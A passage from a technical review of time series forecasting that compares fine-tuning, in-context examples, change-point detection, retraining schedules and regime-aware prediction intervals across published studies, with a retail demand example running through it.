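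For electricity load, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Time Series Foundation Models for Electrical Load Forecasting* (2026) reports somewhat larger gains for Chronos-2. LoRA lowered the error by 4.6% for buildings, 5.9% for cities, 3.1% for regions and 3.3% for countries, while full fine-tuning lowered it by between 0.1% and 4.5%. The LoRA figures are slightly optimistic because they use the rank with the lowest test error at each level.

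Fine-tuning one model on a whole collection can also be enough. On the German rivers, a single fine-tuned Chronos-2 matched the specialised networks, although Ansari and colleagues did not give it the soil and elevation data that those networks received. It had to infer the differences between rivers from their flow, rainfall and temperature records, as a flexible global model can when the window is informative. But on data from a single home, Karaouli and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered TimesFM's error by only 3%, from 4.63 to 4.49, and a small network trained from scratch still beat it.

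### When local training catches up

Before fine-tuning a pretrained model, the retailer should check whether a classical method would do as well. In July 2026, Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, measured how much data classical methods need to catch up. They define the break-even point as the smallest training set with which the best classical method matches the best pretrained model used zero-shot:

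$$n^*=\min\{n:\ \text{Error}_{\text{classical}}(n)\le \text{Error}_{\text{pretrained}}\}.$$

The pretrained models were two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, three of Moirai and the small model Lag-Llama. The classical methods were the seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and boosted trees. Jerome and Simon trained them on the most recent 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data from 30 datasets.

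On 16 of the 30 datasets, classical methods never caught up with the pretrained models. On six, they needed at most 5% of the training data to catch up. Most of these six were smooth, persistent series, such as exchange rates and wind power, for which simple extrapolation works well. On the other eight, classical methods needed between 20% and 100% of the data. With all the training data, the best pretrained model was ahead on 18 datasets.

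Fine-tuning rarely changed this picture. With all the training data, LoRA improved on the best zero-shot model on 16 of the 30 datasets, but the median improvement was 0.6%. It was more than 5% better on three datasets and more than 5% worse on eleven. The worst results came from short series:

| Dataset | Training values | Increase in MASE with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| M4 weekly | 227 | 52% |
| M4 monthly | 46 | 51% |
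| M3 quarterly | 26 | 28% |
| Monthly tourism | 145 | 23% |
| M4 hourly | 420 | 15% |

Full fine-tuning and LoRA each beat zero-shot use on only nine of the 30 datasets, and fine-tuning could fail completely. On monthly hospital data, the largest Moirai model had a MASE of 20 to 26 after fine-tuning on the smallest training sets, compared with 1.22 for the best zero-shot model.

The size of these losses is less surprising given how the datasets were built. Jerome and Simon reduced each collection to a single series by averaging up to 50 of its series, or up to 200 for some M4 data. Every model was fine-tuned on that one series, which sometimes had fewer than 50 values, and had no other series to learn from. The study shows that fine-tuning on one short series is a bad idea, but not that fine-tuning on 5,000 short series fails. Its data also can't be used to compare adapters for each group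 with adapters for a whole collection.

The break-even points also depend on the set-up. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA were fitted to at most the latest 200 values, with a season of at most 24 steps, so neither could represent a yearly cycle in weekly data. This favours the pretrained models on weekly influenza cases and M4 weekly. Choosing the best of six pretrained models after seeing the test results also favours them, so a user who commits to one model will usually reach break-even sooner.

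Jerome and Simon recommend using a pretrained model without fine-tuning if a series has fewer than 700 training values and is at least slightly seasonal. Ten datasets met this condition. With less than 20% of the history, classical methods were less accurate than pretrained models on four of them and had too few values to fit on the other six. With the full history, classical methods were more accurate on four of the ten. On M3 monthly, for example, ARIMA's MASE was 0.60, against 2.06 for the best pretrained model.

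For other series, the recommendation is a small trial on 5% to 10% of the data. Simple features such as length, seasonality and noise did not predict which kind of method would perform best. A classifier that used them was right for 40% of the datasets, compared with 53% for always guessing that the pretrained models would still perform best.

### Related series as context

A retailer with too little data for fine-tuning can still include histories of related products in the model's input as examples. In the earlier example of two groups with coefficients 0.9 and 0.1, the best shared forecaster had an MSE of 0.75 when it saw only one past value. Adding a few complete histories from the same group would let the model estimate the coefficient and bring the MSE close to 0.59 without changing any parameters. The retailer still has to know which products are related, but now to choose the examples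 rather than to train the model.

*In-Context Fine-Tuning for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2024) tests a version of TimesFM that accepts example series along with the series to forecast. On the Monash archive, a public collection of forecasting datasets, the model's mean absolute error relative to a naive forecast was 0.675 with four examples and 0.643 with fifty, about 5% lower.

In Chronos-2, some attention layers combine values within one series over time, and others combine the values of all series in a group at the same point in time. The user chooses the groups. Ansari and colleagues forecast German consumer prices for 110 product categories, grouped under broader headings such as food. Forecasting each category alone, Chronos-2 was about as accurate as exponential smoothing and ARIMA. With the groups, it had significantly lower errors than both for most categories, three months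 and twelve months ahead. Sharing context between series also helped on a benchmark of mostly unrelated single series, especially where histories were short. These tests don't show whether grouping by heading is better than grouping at random.

The effect of examples is easier to isolate in a third model, Walmart's iAmTime, which receives examples as pairs of a history and what followed. In *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks*, Saha and Shmakov (2026) tested it on fev-bench with four examples per task and with none. The examples raised the skill score from 37.1% to 37.8% on the 32 tasks with single series, but did not change it on tasks with several related series or with extra inputs such as promotions. On single series from GIFT-Eval, the CRPS, where lower is better, was 0.354 with examples and 0.351 without, so the examples did not help.

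Bad examples hurt the forecasts more than good examples helped them. When Saha and Shmakov swapped the outcomes between examples, so that each history came with the wrong continuation, the skill score on single series fell to 30.9%. It fell to 20.4% when the examples came from a different kind of task, such as classification. Neither test used examples from the wrong group of series, which is the mistake a retailer is most likely to make. But the tests show that the model relies on its examples, so a forecast for toys could get worse if the retailer picks groceries as examples.

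## Trials of regime detection and updating over time

Groups and adapters handle differences between products, but they don't help when the rule for one product changes, as when a toy's craze ends and a good week no longer predicts another. The retailer can then improve its forecasts by recognising the change and by using newer data. Most remedies do both. A forecaster that updates on a fixed schedule takes no account of regimes, so its results show how much newer data helps on its own.

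### False alarms and delay

A change-point detector checks each new value for signs that the process has changed. The running-sum detector, or CUSUM, is one of the simplest. To watch for a rise in level, the retailer converts each week's sales into a score $z_t$, the distance from the old average in standard deviations, and computes

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+z_t-0.5).$$

While the level stays the same, the sum tends to fall back to zero. After the level rises by one standard deviation, the sum grows by half a unit per week on average. The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold, and estimates when the change happened from the last week in which the sum was zero.

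Suppose a product with average sales of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 moves up to an average of 110. The next eight weeks bring sales of 112, 105, 118, 109, 113, 107, 116 and 111, so the sum goes to 0.7, 0.7, 2.0, 2.4, 3.2, 3.4, 4.5 and 5.1. A detector with a threshold of 3 raises the alarm in the fifth week, and one with a threshold of 5 in the eighth. With independent, normally distributed noise, the averages are:

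| Threshold | Weeks until a false alarm | Weeks until the rise is detected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 930 | 10.4 |

At a rate of one false alarm per series every 930 weeks, a retailer with a million series would get more than 1,000 false alarms a week. A threshold of 3 would shorten the delay by four weeks and produce about 8,500 false alarms a week.

The delay matters most when regimes are short. The next table compares three ways to forecast the product after the rise. The first keeps forecasting 100. The second does the same until an alarm after ten weeks, then uses the average of all sales since the rise. The third uses no detection and always forecasts the average of the last ten weeks. The figures are the squared error that each method adds over the whole regime, in units of the noise variance.

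| Length of the new regime | Never updated | Detector | Average of the last 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 13.0 | 10.3 | 5.2 |
| 26 weeks | 26.0 | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| 52 weeks | 52.0 | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| 104 weeks | 104.0 | 12.4 | 14.3 |

The rolling average has the lower error unless the regime lasts more than about 83 weeks, even though the calculation favors the detector by ignoring its false alarms. Detection works better for large changes. If the level rises by two standard deviations, the average delay at the same threshold is four weeks, and the detector has the lower error once the regime lasts longer than about half a year.

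### Refitting after an alarm or on a schedule

After an alarm, the usual next step is to refit the forecaster. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025) uses the PELT algorithm to split the history at its change points, then retrains the forecaster from scratch on the values after the last one. This suits large changes better than small ones, because data from before a small change would still help.

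*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) compares refitting after an alarm with monthly refitting at the Dutch bank ING. The bank forecasts the processor and memory load of its servers two weeks ahead, with a separate LightGBM model for each series. The trial covered 16 hourly series over about nine months. The detector tracked features of each series, such as its variance and autocorrelation, rather than forecast errors, which the bank's rules on exporting data made unavailable. Refitting after alarms was about as accurate as monthly refitting in most cases and needed less computing, but monthly refitting was better for series that changed rapidly. After each alarm, the detector is inactive while it collects a new reference window, which is a handicap when another change follows soon. The trial was small, with time for only about six monthly refits after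 ten weeks of initial training and validation.

*Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Kwak, Jung and Park, 2026) reports a larger comparison of update policies on eight public datasets. All policies started from the same trained model, forecast 96 steps ahead from 96 past values, and updated the model by continuing its training on the latest 1,000 time steps. They differed only in when they updated it. ADWIN, a standard detector, raises an alarm when recent errors differ enough from older ones. The new method, PILOT, uses a small network that predicts from recent errors whether the model's error will rise over the next 48 hours. The table shows the MSE of the linear model DLinear on five of the datasets, with the number of updates in brackets.

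| | Never updated | Fixed schedule | ADWIN | PILOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer readings, hourly | 0.4572 | 0.4514 (16) | 0.4533 (11) | 0.4501 (17) |
| Transformer readings, 15-minute | 0.1756 | 0.1603 (35) | 0.1625 (17) | 0.1598 (22) |
| Electricity use | 0.1963 | 0.1957 (25) | 0.1963 (6) | 0.1962 (32) |
| Exchange rates | 0.0888 | 0.0785 (7) | 0.0844 (1) | 0.0776 (23) |
| Weather | 0.1911 | 0.1827 (18) | 0.1849 (12) | 0.1819 (14) |

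Across the eight datasets, updating the model on the schedule reduced error by 4.5% on average compared with never updating it, and updating it when ADWIN detected a change reduced error by 3.4%. The schedule had the lower error on seven of the eight. ADWIN saved computing, though, because it needed half as many updates.

PILOT had the best average rank with all three networks, including DLinear, but it beat the schedule in the table by at most about 1%. Its largest lead was on exchange rates, where it updated the model more than three times as often as the schedule did, so newer data may explain part of that lead. Kwak and colleagues found PILOT significantly better in 14 of 18 comparisons with other policies, but they counted three training runs per dataset as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than eight datasets can provide. Most of the gain in this trial therefore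 comes from newer data, and choosing when to update adds little.

PILOT also has a built-in delay, because the full error of a 96-step forecast can be calculated only after 96 steps. That takes four days for hourly data and 96 days for daily exchange rates.

*When to Retrain* (2026) reports a similar result for classification, where a model assigns labels to a stream of examples. After abrupt changes in simulated streams, models retrained on a schedule were right 70% of the time, compared with 61% for models retrained after an ADWIN alarm. The gap was wider after gradual changes (71% against 55%), probably because a gradual change has no clear moment to detect. When old regimes returned, retraining after an alarm was slightly more accurate (58% against 56%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the task was classification, these results support the forecasting evidence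 only by analogy.

### How much updating a global model needs

In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) compared retraining schedules for ten global models, ranging from pooled regression and boosted trees to neural networks. The study used two retail collections: daily sales of 28,298 Walmart products from M5, and weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. For M5, the schedules ranged from retraining every week to not retraining for a full year, and each model made forecasts from every day of the test year.

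For most models, the retraining interval hardly affected the accuracy of single-value forecasts. A year without retraining raised the error by less than 5%, and on the weekly data, retraining less often slightly improved the forecasts. But on M5, the error of the forecast ranges rose steadily as retraining became less frequent. A retailer that sets its safety stock from these ranges therefore has more reason to retrain than one that uses only the central forecast. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* reports that global models lose less accuracy than local ones when retrained less often.

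Zanotti attributes the result to stable demand. The M5 sample also contained only products with at least two years of sales, which excludes new products. Another reason is that a model with old parameters still receives new inputs. The boosted trees, for example, used recent sales and rolling averages that were up to date for every forecast.

Normalising each context window updates the level and scale in the same way. Suppose a model forecasts next week as $m+\phi(x-m)$, where $x$ is the latest value and $m$ the average of the last $L$ weeks. If the level rises by $\delta$ and $k$ of the $L$ weeks come from the new regime, the forecast is too low by

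$$(1-\phi)\Big(1-\frac{k}{L}\Big)\delta$$

on average. With $\phi=0.5$, a rise of 10 units and a 26-week window, the forecast is 5 units too low at first, 2.5 units after 13 weeks, and correct after 26. Had the model stored the old average as a parameter, it would stay 5 units too low until somebody re-estimated it. Normalisation needs no detector and raises no false alarms, but it cannot correct $\phi$.

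*CLOUDADV* (2026), a study of how to choose the size of cloud servers, points out that zero-shot forecasting needs no trigger for retraining, because the model has no parameters fitted to the user's data that could become outdated. Old values in the context window can still slow the model's recovery after a change of rule.

Test-time adaptation goes further and keeps adjusting some of the model's parameters to the latest values while the model is in use. This can make forecasts worse if the regime then changes. In the San Diego traffic trial, adapting Chronos-2 to each window raised its weekend error, while a rule that switched forecasters by the calendar lowered the error over the whole period. That rule had no detection delay because the start of a weekend is known in advance.

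### MACROCAST and monthly re-estimation

Statistical agencies release new economic data on a fixed schedule and also revise old figures. A model trained on the revised figures has learned from numbers that nobody had at the time. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) therefore fine-tunes a small forecasting model again at every monthly release, using only the data as published up to that month.

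The network has one million parameters. The researchers first train it for about 28 hours on some ten million synthetic series with no economic data. A single release holds too few observations for fine-tuning even a small network, so they use it to generate more. From each release they produce 2,100 artificial panels, each with 400 months of about 126 American economic series, in four ways:

- A dynamic factor model, in which up to three hidden common factors drive all the series, supplies 300 panels.
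- Vector autoregressions, which forecast each series from the past of the others as well as its own, supply 500.
- Separate autoregressions for each series supply 400.
- The remaining 900 panels consist of blocks of the published data, each two to eight years long, joined in random order.

Fine-tuning takes about nine minutes on one graphics processor, and the whole monthly update takes less than 45.

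The test covers 123 series and forecasts made from August 1999 to December 2024, excluding those for the first half of 2020. The table gives the median ratio of each model's root mean squared error to that of an AR(1) model re-estimated every month, so lower is better. "Same month" means an estimate for the current month, made before its figure is published.

| | Same month | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 12 months |
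|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.029 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | **0.952** | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | **0.971** | **0.987** | **0.995** |

MACROCAST beat the AR(1) model in roughly 80% of the combinations of series and horizon. The typical gain was small, but it was much larger for some series. For employment one month ahead, MACROCAST's error was 25% below that of the AR(1) model, compared with 15% for Chronos-2. Chronos-2 did much better on housing, where its error twelve months ahead was 24% below that of the AR(1) model, compared with 8% for MACROCAST. Chronos-2 may have had an unfair advantage throughout, because its training data could include the outcomes being forecast.

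The trial does not show that monthly re-estimation caused these gains. The researchers did not test a version fine-tuned once in 1999 and left unchanged, so the benefit of fresh data cannot be separated from the benefit of training on economic patterns at all. Each release adds only one month to a history of several hundred, and the statistical models used to generate the artificial panels have constant coefficients, so this re-estimation adapts slowly to a new regime. That would explain why MACROCAST forecast the federal funds rate substantially worse than the AR(1) model during the rapid increases of 2022 and 2023, although it had done much better than that model when the central bank cut the rate in 2008 and 2009.

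### Changes with a known date

Forecasters sometimes know when a change will happen but not what its effect will be. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, measured how much knowing the date helps. They trained small transformers on simulated sequences of 30 examples, in which one linear rule replaced another somewhere between the tenth and twentieth example.

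Without the date of the change, the transformer's error just afterwards was almost ten times that of a model starting with no data, and it needed several more examples to recover. Given the date from the next step onwards, it recovered at once. Given the date in advance, it avoided the jump in error and did no worse than a model starting with no data. Without the date, the transformer came close to the best possible forecast from the information it had, which is a weighted average over all possible change dates. Better training therefore could not have removed its delay.

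Dudley and colleagues then tested a pretrained model on real data without retraining it. They arranged Thai infectious disease records from 1980 to 2021 into episodes of 30 observations around policy changes, and gave the model the other episodes as examples. Adding the distance to the policy change as an input reduced the mean absolute error by about 25% for forecasts that started shortly before the change and extended past it. The advantage faded as values from the new regime became available. All versions of the model also received the expected direction of the effect, so the 25% reduction came only from knowing the date of the change. The examples could include episodes from later years, which a real forecaster would not have had.

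Including the date of a central bank meeting similarly improved forecasts of the federal funds rate and American share prices one day ahead. These gains come from knowing about the regime, because the model with the date had no fresher data than the model without it. For the retailer, the obvious equivalents are the dates of planned price changes and shop closures.

### Experts weighted by the current input

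A forecaster can also contain several experts, each suited to different conditions, and weight them according to the current input. *AdaST* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks of sensors. It has separate experts for the location, the time of day, the day of the week, and the combination of place and time. It uses them to split the input into three parts: one that depends on each sensor's own past, one that depends on other sensors, and one that depends on both. It then forecasts from each part and combines the results with weights that vary by place and time.

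AdaST's mean absolute error was 0.2% to 1.5% lower than that of the best of 16 other models on three Californian traffic datasets, and 4.3% lower on air quality data from Boston. The next table shows how much the error rose when the researchers removed one component.

| Component removed | Boston air quality | California traffic (PEMS07) |
|---|---|---|
| Location expert | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| Time-of-day expert | 1.2% | 6.4% |
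| Day-of-week expert | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Learned weights | 7.6% | 5.9% |

Differences between places matter more for air quality, and the time of day matters more for traffic. The traffic models receive only the last hour of readings, which often does not show whether a morning rush is about to begin, so knowing the time of day helps. These percentages probably overstate the value of each part. Without its time-of-day expert, AdaST had a larger error on the traffic data than STID, the small network with simple labels, which suggests that the reduced versions were poorly balanced.

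A model can identify such regimes from the clock without delay, but regimes in financial markets follow no timetable. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Forecasting and Gate-Localized Conformal Prediction for Multivariate Nonstationary Time Series* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how strongly the prices of 55 Chinese commodity futures will fluctuate. Its experts use past data over eight spans, from five minutes to 20 hours of trading. A small network, the gate, sets the experts' weights from recent volatility. To limit the damage from a bad gate, the method starts from the expert that did best on validation data and lets the others adjust its forecast only as far as doing so helped on that data.

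With simple linear experts, the complete method, which also uses the forecasts for related commodities, lowered the MSE four hours ahead by 10% compared with the best baseline. With the transformer PatchTST as the expert, the reduction was 0.6%. Much of the gain with linear experts may therefore come from added nonlinearity, as in the trials of Khoury and colleagues.

### Prediction intervals by regime and recency

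An outdated regime also distorts the forecast ranges, because methods that correct them rely on past errors. Wang and colleagues tried the simplest regime-aware correction on traffic speeds, widening the ranges separately for free flow, congestion and transitions. This raised coverage in transitions by only 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, about as much as a single correction for all regimes did. It could do worse in practice, because a forecaster has to guess the coming regime.

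Ma and colleagues instead choose which past errors to learn from. They measure how far earlier forecasts missed, and set the width of the new interval so that it would have contained 90% of the outcomes, counting some misses more than others. A miss from time $g$ has a weight at time $t$ proportional to

$$\lambda^{\,t-g}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert \pi_g-\pi_t\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}\Big).$$

The first factor shrinks with age. The second shrinks as the gate's expert weights at that time, $\pi_g$, differ more from the current ones, $\pi_t$, which serve as a description of the regime. They judged the intervals by a score that adds a penalty for outcomes outside the interval to its width, so lower is better. With PatchTST as the forecaster, they also tested each factor alone:

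| | 15 minutes ahead | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival method | 3.68 | 2.57 | 2.44 | 3.53 |
| Recency only | 3.65 | 2.55 | 2.35 | 3.55 |
| Similar regime only | 3.83 | 3.31 | 3.39 | 6.22 |
| Both | 3.56 | 2.46 | 2.18 | 2.93 |

Errors from similar regimes were a poor guide when the method ignored how old they were. Recent errors alone did about as well as the best competing method, and adding regime similarity to recency improved the score by 3% to 17%.

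With the linear experts, the full method's lead over its rivals grew from 6.5% at 15 minutes to 33% at eight hours, but most of that lead came from calibrating the upper and lower ends of the interval separately. A version with symmetric intervals beat the best rival by at most 3% and was 10% worse at eight hours. The test covers only the last 15% of a single year of trading, which is too short to contain many regimes.
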